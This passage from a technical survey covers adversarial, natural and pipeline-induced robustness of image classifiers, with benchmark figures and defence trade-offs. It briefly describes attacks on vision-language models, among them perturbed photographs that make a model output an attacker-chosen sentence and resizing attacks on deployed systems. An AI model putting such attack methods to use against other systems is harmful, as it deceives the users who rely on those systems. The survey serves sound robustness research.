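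Robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is still only an upper bound, because other attacks can find examples that it misses. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) limits the number of pixels an attacker may change, rather than the size of each change. Across 13 CIFAR-10 settings, its new attack succeeded in 455 cases where an existing one failed, and failed in 263 where the existing one succeeded. Using both would therefore have given a lower robust accuracy than using either alone. For the same reason, RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, runs AutoAttack on every entry but also invites adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. It lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each entry.

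### Where CIFAR-10 and ImageNet stand

Scores have risen substantially. In 2020, Croce and Hein measured 44.04% on CIFAR-10 for a well-known adversarially trained network from 2018, and 59.53% for the best network in their test. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) now holds the leaderboard record at 75.28%. On ImageNet, the one ℓ∞ network that Croce and Hein tested scored 27.6%, and *MeanSparse* reached 62.12%. Larger-scale training has produced higher ImageNet scores outside the leaderboard. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% for a network with a billion weights, trained on a billion images, and *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports 71.54%.

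The leaderboard records may overstate robustness. Amini and colleagues took networks that others had trained and added an operation that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, so its gradient is zero in that range. They mention this as an obstacle to training, but it can also hinder an attacker who relies on gradients, an effect called gradient masking. A fairer test would compute the attack's gradients as if the operation were absent. If the whole gain came from masking, the records would fall to the original networks' scores, 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 59.56% on ImageNet.

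Small differences on ImageNet may also come from the choice of pictures. *EasyRobust* (2025) reports that RobustBench uses a sample of 5,000. The margin of error is about 1.4 points at that size and about 3 points with 1,000 pictures. The Swin-L network in the table above, which appears to be the one Amini and colleagues started from, scores 62.3% on the smaller sample and 59.56% on the leaderboard. That difference is as large as the gain from their method.

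The highest possible robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is probably below 100%. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, cite earlier work in which robust accuracy levelled off near 90% as training grew, partly because some of the attacked pictures fool people too. Changing pixel values by eight levels can evidently turn a 32-by-32 picture into a picture of something else, making the original label wrong.

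Vision-language models are vulnerable to the same attacks. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of the model LLaVA with questions about attacked photographs. The ordinary version got 0% right, the version with an adversarially trained image encoder got 23%, and the version with adversarial training throughout got 61%. Letting a model reason for longer helped much more if its encoder was already fairly robust.

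### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this drop in accuracy for all 186 models on four RobustBench leaderboards, the newest of which dates from 2024. The table gives averages. The last two columns show how many points lower the robust models score on unaltered pictures, compared first with an ordinary model of the same or similar architecture and then with the best ordinary model of any kind.

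| Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Shortfall, similar architecture | Shortfall, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 8.52 | 17.88 |

(CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.) The last column combines the shortfall due to robustness with the effects of differences in size, design and training data, so the comparison by architecture is more informative. Even that comparison is rough, because Bunzel had to use a related architecture for 94 of the models. Sometimes the substitute was smaller than the robust network, which makes the shortfall look smaller. With exact matches only, the shortfall on CIFAR-100 drops to 13.96 points. All 30 ImageNet models had exact matches, so 8.52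 points is the most reliable of these figures.

Adversarially robust models have come to lose less accuracy on clean images over time. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.94% accuracy on clean images, nearly five points above the average for all 30.

### What the score means

Robust accuracy measures security against one stated attacker, and the search for adversarial perturbations also shows the directions in which a small change affects the model most. Robust accuracy doesn't show how often the model will fail in use, because the changes made by blur or a new decoder aren't chosen to follow those directions. It is also a poor guide to security against attackers with different constraints. Talluri cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine attack types and 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst combination was below random guessing.

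Robust networks don't necessarily classify pictures as people do, either. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because exactly one network in each pair could match a person's choice. The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

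A more basic objection is that hardly any real attacker is bound by the rules assumed in the defence literature, where the attacker receives a random picture and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined that literature and looked for a real system where an attacker would need the change to be undetectable. They found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the video or film a screen, and their viewers don't mind, while spammers design their pictures from scratch.

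Norms also match human perception poorly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but counts as a large change under the usual norms. Gilmer and colleagues showed what the limit leaves out by attacking a digit classifier that was then the strongest under the ℓ∞ rules. When they altered only background pixels, by any amount, its accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the digit at a random angle, needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

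They also point out that an attacker may not have to alter a picture at all. The attacker can submit ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong, and a defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier. The average robust ImageNet model mislabels 27% of unaltered pictures, according to Bunzel's figures.

Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with this last argument in the paper itself. He thought an attacker cares less about how many errors exist than about whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and gradient attacks produce such errors. He wanted researchers to weigh clean against robust accuracy by estimating how often an attacker will be present. Bunzel's ImageNet averages allow a rough calculation. If an ordinary model gets nothing right under attack, a robust one gains 46.69 points on attacked pictures and loses 8.52 on the rest, so the two models have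 equal overall accuracy when the attacked share is 8.52/(8.52 + 46.69), or about 15%. Few systems face that many attacks, though a single successful attack may do more harm than many ordinary mistakes.

RobustBench defends norm-limited tests partly on other grounds, such as their use in transfer learning and in making networks easier to interpret. Goodfellow likewise saw value in them as basic research. These are good reasons to study small perturbations, but relying on them largely concedes that the tests provide little information about most practical security. The strongest practical argument for norm limits may be that they make scoring automatic. If the change is small enough, the original label still applies, and nobody has to look at the attacked picture.

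Vision-language models have since created a more plausible threat. McDonald and colleagues altered photographs to make a model write a sentence of the attacker's choosing. If a user passes on such a picture in good faith, the attacker benefits from its looking normal. But even then, the picture only has to avoid suspicion, and the attacker can choose which picture to alter.

### When the picture passes through a pipeline first

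Most experimenters add the perturbation after resizing, but a real attacker more often has to supply a file. Decoding and resizing that file can weaken the perturbation. If a pixel has the value 120 and the attack adds 0.4, saving the image with whole-number pixel values rounds it back to 120. Compression similarly rounds away faint, fine patterns. Resizing can remove a change entirely, as in the earlier example of anti-aliased shrinking, where each new pixel is computed from eight old ones and changes of +4 and −4 to alternate pixels cancel exactly.

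An attacker who takes the resizing into account can avoid this loss. The weights add up to one, so changing all eight pixels by +4 also changes the new pixel by +4. The attacker can find such changes by calculating gradients through the resize routine. Rounding and JPEG compression are harder to handle because a rounding function has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Attackers therefore calculate the gradient as if rounding left the value unchanged, then check the result on the real pipeline.

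Random preprocessing also makes attacks harder, because the best perturbation differs from run to run. Croce and Hein attacked randomised defences by averaging 20 gradients at each step. One defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%, and that of a version without adversarial training fell from 40.8% to 18.2%. Talluri cites work in which defences that clean a picture with an image generator before classifying it also saw their apparent robustness collapse once attackers computed gradients correctly and sampled the randomness often enough.

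How well a perturbation survives a change in the pipeline also depends on the attack. FAB stops on or just past the decision boundary, so a small variation in the classifier is likely to undo its effect, as Croce and Hein note. PGD can continue past the boundary. In the two-pixel example, the lead was −1 when the label first changed and −5 a step later. A different decoder or number format is more likely to restore the correct label when the lead is −1 than when it is −5.

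Attacks can also target preprocessing. Parmar and colleagues describe hidden pictures, but a visible detail can also disappear during preprocessing. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, made pairs of pictures that call for opposite answers to the same question but become identical, bit for bit, after resizing. No model can do better than chance on such a pair, however robust its weights. Their method could produce pairs for 17 of the 20 resizing configurations they examined. They also cite resizing attacks on deployed vision-language systems, and work in which researchers identified a system's preprocessing just by sending it queries.

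An attacker could, in principle, exploit differences between platforms in a similar way. If one system checks a picture and another acts on it, and the two decode or resize it differently, the attacker could look for a picture that passes the check but misleads the second system. A norm-limited test of either network alone would not detect this problem.

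## How the three kinds of change differ

An attacker chooses a perturbation for the error it causes, and nobody chooses the weather. Engineers choose the library, chip or number format that produces pipeline noise, but usually for speed, cost or compatibility. Tang and colleagues listed some further differences for image classifiers:

| Property | Adversarial noise | Natural noise | System noise |
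|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the model | yes | no | no |
| Visible to people | no | yes | no |
| Frequency | low | high | high |
| Independent of the image | no | yes | yes |
| Computational cost | high | middle | low |

System noise here means only differences in decoders and resize routines. Several entries no longer hold if system noise also includes number formats and the rest of the pipeline, and some are doubtful even under the narrower definition.

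### Testing the entries

The table correctly shows that decoding doesn't depend on the model, since a decoder returns the same pixels whichever network receives them. Precision errors do depend on the model, because a network's weights and intermediate results determine the scale of an 8-bit format.

The resize rule is the same for every image, but its effect depends on the image. Suppose a program shrinks a row of pixels to a quarter of its length, using either plain or anti-aliased bilinear interpolation. In a patch of sky where every pixel is 200, both versions return 200, because the weights add up to one. But if the old pixels are 50 up to number 42 and 200 from number 43 onward, the new pixel at position 41.5 is 50 in the plain version and 92 in the anti-aliased one. The differences therefore follow the edges of objects. *SysNoise* shows this pattern for resizing and colour conversion,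 while decoder differences look irregular or gather around edges. Its table lists colour conversion as input-dependent and resizing as input-independent, although both apply a fixed rule.

*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) shrank photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged them again and subtracted the originals. It then trained networks to recognise which image collection a photograph came from. One network was right 84.21% of the time when given the photographs and 88.46% when given only the differences. The differences are clearly not random noise, though much of the information in them is presumably fine detail that the shrinking removed.

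Some attacks are exceptions too. Tang and colleagues describe universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a model on many different pictures.

How visible a change is depends more on its size than on its cause. Adversarial perturbations are usually invisible only because most threat models require them to be. Natural changes can also be invisible, as with the two photographs of the water bottle. Pipeline changes are usually invisible, and a new number format doesn't alter the picture at all, but anyone could have seen that the ultrasound frames were squashed.

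Frequency is hard to compare because it is measured in a different unit for each kind of change. A wrong resize routine affects every picture on one device and none on another. Fog affects pictures only on some days. Attacks depend on whether anyone has a reason to attack, so a spam filter faces them constantly and an app that identifies birds hardly ever does. Tang and colleagues give no measurements for "low" and "high", so these entries are best read as guesses about a typical system.

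Repeatability is missing from the table but matters a lot in practice. A given decoder makes the same difference every time, so an engineer can reproduce the failure from the stored file. On a language-model server, the batch size changes with the load, so the same prompt may not fail twice. Nobody can take the same noisy photograph again, which is one reason benchmarks save their corrupted pictures. A saved adversarial picture normally keeps fooling the same model in the same pipeline.

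The three kinds of change also differ in whether the operator can remove the cause. Operators can usually remove pipeline noise by matching the reference pipeline, unless a vendor's closed software prevents it. Better lamps and lenses prevent some natural corruptions, but not those caused by bad weather. An operator can make attacks harder or less rewarding, but the attacker can respond by changing the attack.

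### Average, maximum and list

The three kinds of change also lead to different mathematical questions. With L for the loss, the questions for a picture x with label y are:

| Kind of change | Quantity |
|---|---|
| Natural corruption | average of L(f(c(x)), y) over a distribution of corruptions c |
| Adversarial perturbation | maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε |
| Pipeline noise | L(f₁(x), y), L(f₂(x), y), …, L(f_K(x), y) for K configurations |

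Random samples give a good estimate of the average if the distribution is realistic. Finding the maximum requires a search, which can miss it. But if the list of configurations is finite, the tester can run them all and find the exact maximum.

However, the list of configurations can be long. *SysNoise* covers four decoders, up to 11 resize routines, three number formats and two options for each of four other settings, which gives a detector up to 4 × 11 × 3 × 2⁴ = 2,112 configurations. Testing one setting at a time takes far fewer runs but can be misleading, because the combined effect of several changes isn't the sum of their separate effects. Switching ResNet-50 to 8-bit integers lowered its score by 0.06 points on its own, but by 1.09 points when added to other changes.

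A tester also has to choose which measure to maximise. Suppose two phones are tested on the same 100 pictures and each mislabels ten, but no picture is mislabelled by both. The worst accuracy on any phone is 90%, but only 80% of the pictures get the right label on both. The 90% figure matters to someone choosing a phone, while the 80% figure matters to a company that promises the same answer on every phone. If the company knows how many customers use each phone, it can also calculate an average accuracy weighted by those numbers.

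### Between the average and the maximum

An average can hide rare disasters, while a maximum can rest on a single perturbation that would almost never occur by chance. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a scale between the two:

loss at q = (E over δ of L(f(x + δ), y)^q)^(1/q)

At q = 1 this is the average loss, and as q grows it approaches the maximum. If 99 out of 100 equally likely perturbations give a loss of 0.1 and the last gives 10, the result is 0.2 at q = 1, about 1.0 at q = 2 and 6.3 at q = 10.

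They measured these losses on CIFAR-10 for perturbations that change each pixel value by up to 0.03 of its range:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| With random perturbations | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained network performs worst of the three on average but best from q = 100 onward, so which network is most robust depends on how heavily the user weights rare failures. For the ordinary network, even the loss at q = 1,000 is far below the loss under attack, so either the harmful perturbations are extremely rare or the sampling missed them. The results for large q depend on the sampling method. At q = 1,000, the ordinary network's loss was 1.216 with plain random sampling and 4.991 with a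 method that moves towards perturbations with high loss.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) objects that q is difficult to choose because the value used in training has no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting model.

Probabilistic robustness is easier to interpret. It is the probability that the model gives the right answer after a random perturbation:

PR(x) = P over δ of (f(x + δ) = y)

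A user can then set a tolerance ρ and count a picture as robust if PR(x) is at least 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.01, at most one random perturbation in a hundred may cause an error. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training methods on this basis. The table shows results in percent for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise. The column headings give the maximum size of the noise.

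| Training | No change | AutoAttack | Noise, 0.03 | Noise, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.00 | 97.64 | 47.07 |
| With uniform noise | 94.17 | 0.00 | 99.12 | 70.48 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 |

AutoAttack makes the ordinary network misclassify every picture, but random noise of 0.03, which is close to the usual attack limit of 8/255, rarely changes its answer. Zhang and colleagues overstate the benefit of adversarial training when they conclude that it improves probabilistic robustness "for free", because the noise results exclude pictures that the network already gets wrong without noise. Multiplying those results by clean accuracy gives a fairer comparison. At a noise level of 0.03, the ordinary network classifies about 92.6% of pictures correctly and the adversarially trained one 83.5%. At 0.12 the figures are 44.6% and 79.5%, so adversarial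 training improves accuracy under noise only if the noise is strong.

### Why random changes do so little

The gap between random noise and an attack comes from the large number of pixel values. A linear classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If all the weights have the same size, with varying signs, and the weight vector has length 1, each weight has size 1/√150,528, or about 1/388.

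Now change every input by 1/255, one brightness level. The length of this change, its ℓ2 norm, is √150,528/255 = 1.52. An attacker gives each change the sign that lowers the score, so all the effects add up:

150,528 × 1/388 × 1/255 = 1.52

With random signs most of the effects cancel. The standard deviation of the total is

√150,528 × 1/388 × 1/255 = 0.004

The attack moves the score 388 times as far as a typical random change of the same length. If the correct label leads by 0.5, an attacker can erase that lead by changing each input by only a third of a brightness level. Random changes would need to be about 128 levels each for their typical effect to match the lead.

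In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extended this result to networks whose decision boundaries are nearly flat close to the picture. If the nearest error is at distance r and the picture has d inputs, a step in a random direction has to be about √d × r long to cause an error. They also considered an attacker who can search only among combinations of m random directions, and who needs a step about √(d/m) × r long. If m is 1% of d, this step is only ten times as long as the one an unrestricted attacker needs.

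The formula fitted two ImageNet networks well. When m was between 1% and 25% of the dimensions, the average distances were at most 4% above the prediction. The evidence is weaker for a single random direction, because the condition on the boundary's curvature becomes stricter as m falls. Fawzi and colleagues report that a rough estimate of the curvature met the condition when m was a thousandth of the dimensions, which is still about 150 directions.

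In one experiment, the perturbation could only be a combination of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions in the picture. A perturbation with this recognisable structure still worked as an attack, because searching for the best combination produced an invisible change that altered the label.

### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The same geometry works in reverse: the error rate in random noise indicates how close the nearest error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each input. If a linear classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture, the nearest error is at distance

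d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 inputs, is at a distance of 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. One error in a hundred at that distance thus implies another error 24 times closer.

Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and the two distances were close for most pictures. For one ImageNet picture, 0.1% of the noisy copies with σ = 0.08 were labeled "miniature poodle". The predicted distance to the nearest such error was 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. Ford and colleagues conclude that small adversarial perturbations need no special explanation, because their size is about what the error rate in noise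 would predict.

### Where pipeline differences fall

Resizing changes pixels systematically, but without searching for errors. In the linear example, a pixel difference shifts the score by its length times the cosine of its angle to the weight vector. The cosine is 1 for the attack and typically about 0.0026 for random signs. Networks respond to edges, so if the differences from resizing follow edges, they could have a larger cosine than random noise. A cosine of 0.05 would shift the score by 0.076, about 19 times as much as random signs but only a twentieth as much as the attack.

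Shocher found that resizing an image in several steps can change a classifier's top label. This could happen because the pixel difference is large or because it points in a harmful direction. Showing that resize differences are especially harmful therefore requires comparing them with random noise of the same overall size.

Picking the worst configuration from a list is much weaker than an adversarial attack. If the 2,112 configurations shifted the score independently and at random, the worst shift would on average be less than four times the typical one. Real configurations resemble one another, so the factor should be smaller. This estimate doesn't cover a wrong pooling convention or box rule, which changes the function the software computes rather than slightly changing its input.

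The linear picture has other limits. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one but did no better in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to a boundary that is far from flat. The picture also fits fog and low contrast poorly, because both change many pixels in a coordinated way and Gaussian noise is a poor model for them. On CIFAR-10 pictures with the most severe loss of contrast, an adversarially trained network was right 55% of the time and an ordinary one 85%, even though the adversarially trained network's nearest errors were further away.

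Linear classifiers also don't show how much the choice of norm matters. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) explains that switching norms only stretches or compresses a linear classifier's curve of errors against perturbation size. With more complicated boundaries, the curve's shape can also change, so robustness under one norm may be a poor guide to robustness under another.

### Borderline cases

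Some changes fit more than one category, depending on what counts as the source input. JPEG compression is a corruption if it happens before the service receives the file, and pipeline noise if the service adds it afterwards. Testers can also add compression by accident. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on noisy pictures against ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise. It scored 57% when they added the noise in memory and 10% on the published JPEG files, although people can hardly see the difference. Averaged over the five noise levels, compression lowered this network's score by 27.2 points and an ordinary network's by 3.7. The noise-trained network had probably adapted to noise that is independent in each pixel, and compression changes that noise.

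Preprocessing can reverse the effect of compression. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) scored detectors by how often they rank a random generated picture above a random real one. Compression raised one detector's score from 0.740 to 0.762 when the program first resized pictures to 512 pixels, but lowered it from 0.735 to 0.693 without resizing. The paper attributes the improvement partly to a bias in the dataset's file formats, so the higher score doesn't mean that compression makes generated pictures easier to recognise.

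Similarly, pixelation is a natural corruption when it comes from a low-resolution camera, but pipeline noise when an app shrinks a picture to a thumbnail and then enlarges it for the network. The network may receive identical pixels in both cases, but the app's developer can restore the lost detail only in the second, by using the original file.

Natural and pipeline effects mix in a camera. *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (2026), a paper on detecting messages hidden in pictures, explains that sensor noise starts out independent in each pixel and becomes correlated when sharpening, denoising and similar steps combine neighbouring pixels. The original fluctuation is natural, but its pattern in the saved file depends on the software. Adding independent noise to a finished photograph therefore isn't a very realistic way to imitate a noisy camera. Processing may also continue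 after the picture leaves the camera. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) notes that various services sharpen pictures automatically.

Hardware bit errors change the stored weights, so they aren't pipeline noise in the sense used here. *SysNoise* cites work by Stutz and colleagues on chips that run at low voltage to save energy and sometimes corrupt stored bits. Rounding a weight to an 8-bit integer moves it by at most half a step, unless it is out of range. Flipping the lowest bit moves it by one step, and flipping the highest moves it by 128 steps, about half the range of the format. The natural measure is the average error over many fault patterns if the faults are random, or the maximum error if an attacker can choose the bits.

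### What to do about a failure

An engineer who has kept the source file can start by running it through the reference pipeline. If the answer becomes correct, the deployed pipeline probably caused the error, though a fragile attack can also stop working when the decoder or number format changes. If the reference pipeline gives the same wrong answer, the problem is in the picture or the model.

For a pipeline failure, the next step is to compare the two systems' decoded pixels, resized arrays, raw scores and final answers, in that order. The first stage where they differ by more than rounding is the one to repair, and the repair usually doesn't require retraining. Where the developer can't control the pipeline, training with a random mixture of routines helps. In *SysNoise*, a ResNet-50 trained only with Pillow's bilinear resizing scored between 72.09% and 76.57% across six resize routines,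 while one trained on a mixture of all six scored between 75.79% and 76.44%. The mixture lowered the score by 0.42 points on Pillow's bilinear routine and raised it by 3.70 on the routine that had done worst.

When a model fails under a natural corruption, the engineer needs to know how often that corruption occurs in use. For example, a document scanner that fails on simulated snow needs no repair. If the corruption is common, the options include collecting affected pictures for training, improving the camera or lighting, and asking the user for another photograph when the model's confidence is low.

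When a model fails under attack, the operator should first check whether a realistic attacker exists, meaning someone who can submit the altered input, gains from the error and has no easier method. If so, the operator can restrict access, add a check that doesn't rely on the same model, or use adversarial training, and should then repeat the attack against the changed system. Without a plausible attacker, adversarial training is hard to justify because it causes an average loss of 8.5 points on clean ImageNet pictures.

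## Whether robustness to one kind carries over to the others

Choosing a larger model usually improves robustness to pipeline noise (such as a new decoder), natural corruptions (such as blur) and adversarial attacks. Many defences, however, help with one of these while making another worse. The experiments below all used classifiers from 2023 or earlier, so their results may not hold for current vision-language models.

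### Which architectures do best

Tang and colleagues trained 49 architectures on ImageNet with the same augmentation and number of passes through the data, so that differences in training would not hide the effects of design. They also sampled 1,200 networks from three "supernets", large networks from which smaller ones can be extracted.

They scored each kind of change differently. For attacks, they reported the share of pictures classified correctly without an attack that stay correct under one. For corruptions, they subtracted the mean corruption error from 100. For pipeline noise, they used the standard deviation of accuracy across the decoders and resize routines of ImageNet-S (the "spread" below), where lower is better.

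| Test | Three best architectures |
|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, RegNetX-6400M |
| AutoAttack | ViTAE-S, ViT-B/32, DeiT-B |
| ImageNet-C | ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, ResNet-152 |
| ImageNet-S | EfficientNet-B4, DenseNet-201, ResNeXt-50 |

The three leaders under AutoAttack are vision transformers, and all the others are convolutional networks. No transformer reached the top five on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-S. The ImageNet-C leaders are largely the same models that lead on unaltered pictures, which is unsurprising because the score doesn't correct for accuracy on those pictures.

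Within most families, larger models were more robust to all three kinds of change. The main exceptions were EfficientNet, whose larger versions were easier to attack, and lightweight networks such as MobileNetV2. Tang and colleagues suspect that EfficientNet is an exception because its larger versions also take larger images. In their supernets, networks with larger inputs were also less robust to attacks, which supports this explanation. The benefit of size is least certain for pipeline noise, because size had no apparent effect on robustness to it in the supernets.

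Networks of similar size and clean accuracy can differ in their robustness to attacks. WideResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3 have almost the same number of weights and almost the same clean accuracy, but 9.6% of WideResNet-101's correct answers stayed correct under every attack in one set, compared with 4.1% of RepVGG-B3's. Rankings can also change with the strength of a single kind of attack. DeiT did better than ResNeXt against PGD attacks of 0.5/255 and worse against PGD attacks of 2/255.

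The shared training recipe probably put transformers at a disadvantage. ViT-B/16 reached a clean accuracy of 66.7% with it and 75.1% with a recipe designed for transformers. The better recipe also raised its ImageNet-C score from 30.0 to 41.5, about the same as ResNet-50's 41.4 under the shared recipe, and reduced its spread from 0.65 to 0.41 points. Tang and colleagues chose a shared recipe because earlier studies had given transformers stronger augmentation than convolutional networks. Their concern is reasonable, but a shared recipe can also favor one family. Convolutional networks may therefore lead on corruptions and pipeline noise largely because of how the models were trained.

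### What defences do to the other kinds of change

Tang and colleagues also trained selected networks with and without eleven common techniques. The table summarises the effects of five of them on robustness.

| Technique | Attacks | Corruptions | Pipeline noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | usually worse | usually better | worse |
| Mixup | usually worse | usually better | better |
| Pretraining on 14 million pictures | worse | better | worse |
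| Adversarial training, convolutional networks | much better | worse | worse |
| Adversarial training, transformers | much better | slightly better | slightly better |
| Dropout, transformers | usually slightly worse | better | better |

AugMix trains on blends of several altered copies of one picture, while Mixup blends two different pictures and their labels. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.

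The benefit depends heavily on how well the network did to begin with. AugMix raised ResNet-50's ImageNet-C score only from 41.4 to 44.3, but raised that of Mixer-B/16, a patch-based network without attention or convolution, from 26.6 to 40.3. Pretraining added 1.3 points for ResNet-50 and about 20 for ViT-B/16. Mixer-B/16 and ViT-B/16 had both done poorly under the shared recipe.

*SysNoise* compares a ResNet-50 trained with standard augmentation to versions trained with AugMix, two other methods, and combinations of them. The extra augmentation reduced the accuracy drops from a new decoder or a different pooling convention, but increased those from a new resize routine or number format. This fits the result that AugMix increases the spread on ImageNet-S, where nearly all the variation comes from resizing.

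The same optimiser, the rule for adjusting weights during training, can help one network and hurt another. Replacing the standard optimiser, SGD, with AdamW made ResNet and RegNetX less robust to all three kinds of change in most cases. But it raised a MobileNetV3's clean accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6%, its ImageNet-C score from 30.2 to 36.5 and its score under a PGD attack from 11.4 to 21.6.

### Why adversarial training helps with noise and hurts with fog

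Early studies disagreed about whether adversarial training protects against corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a variant helped on a small version of ImageNet-C, and Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training could help on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports the opposite for ImageNet-C and for corrupted handwritten digits. In its ImageNet-C tests, ordinary adversarial training strongly reduced robustness, especially to fog and low contrast. Training against universal perturbations slightly increased average accuracy.

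*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) offers an explanation based on frequency. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, in which high frequencies carry fine detail and low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness. Gaussian noise contains a lot of high-frequency variation, while fog mostly adds low-frequency variation.

When patterns of different frequencies were added to test pictures, an ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise made networks much more robust to the high frequencies but somewhat less robust to the lowest. The networks trained in these ways relied less on fine detail and more on gradual variation, which fog and low contrast disturb. As a result, both methods improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 under all types of noise and many types of blur, but reduced it under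 fog and low contrast.

The average can therefore rise or fall, depending on how many corruptions of each type the benchmark contains and how much a particular training method helps or hurts with each. According to *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), earlier researchers who randomly altered the low frequencies during training made performance on fog worse, even though the same reasoning suggests that training on low-frequency changes should protect against it. Natural images consist mainly of low frequencies, so such changes destroy much of what makes them look natural.

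A varied mixture of alterations seems to work better. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) attributes AugMix's success to its combination of low-, middle- and high-frequency changes, which improves robustness to one group of corruptions without the usual loss on another. The paper's own method adds wave patterns to the mixture and reduces the model's sensitivity at all frequencies.

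*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) reports that adversarial training improves accuracy on corrupted images if the developer chooses a suitable perturbation size, and that its benefits add to those of AugMix and several other methods. The tests used CIFAR-10 and a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Training on Gaussian noise worked less well, partly because networks adapted to the exact noise level they saw in training.

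Tang and colleagues trained with perturbations of up to 8/255, twice the usual limit for testing on ImageNet. This reduced ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.3% to 57.8%. Such a large loss could lower the corruption score even if the network had become better at handling noise. Their result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from weaker perturbations.

### Mixing clean and attacked pictures

Adversarial training lowered ViT-B/16's clean accuracy from 66.6% to 60.1%, a much smaller drop than ResNet-50's. Tang and colleagues then tried a milder method, in which every training batch contains equal numbers of clean pictures and attacked copies. Under the shared recipe, this improved ViT-B/16 on all nine measures they list. They repeated the experiment with the recipe designed for transformers. The table gives four of the measures.

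| Training of ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy, % | Correct answers kept under small attacks, % | ImageNet-C score | Spread, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared recipe | 66.7 | 22.3 | 30.0 | 0.652 |
| Shared recipe with attacked copies | 70.0 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 0.385 |
| Transformer recipe | 75.1 | 18.7 | 41.5 | 0.409 |
| Transformer recipe with attacked copies | 74.7 | 75.8 | 48.5 | 0.378 |

The table supports a more modest conclusion than Tang and colleagues' claim that adversarial training is universally effective for transformers and Mixers. The transformer recipe without attacked pictures gives nearly the same corruption score and spread as the shared recipe with them. The attacked pictures probably made up for augmentation missing from the shared recipe, which is the weaker of the two. Adding them to the transformer recipe still raised the ImageNet-C score by 7 points, but reduced the spread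 by only 0.03. It also slightly lowered clean accuracy and the score for recognising pictures that belong to none of the 1,000 categories.

The protection against attacks was also limited to small perturbations, up to 0.5/255 for ℓ∞ attacks, which is the strength the transformer recipe used in training. Under attacks of up to 8/255, the network kept almost none of its correct answers. The evidence for patch-based networks comes from one transformer and one Mixer. In convolutional networks, mixing clean and attacked pictures still reduced clean accuracy.

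### Three verdicts on adversarial training and pipeline noise

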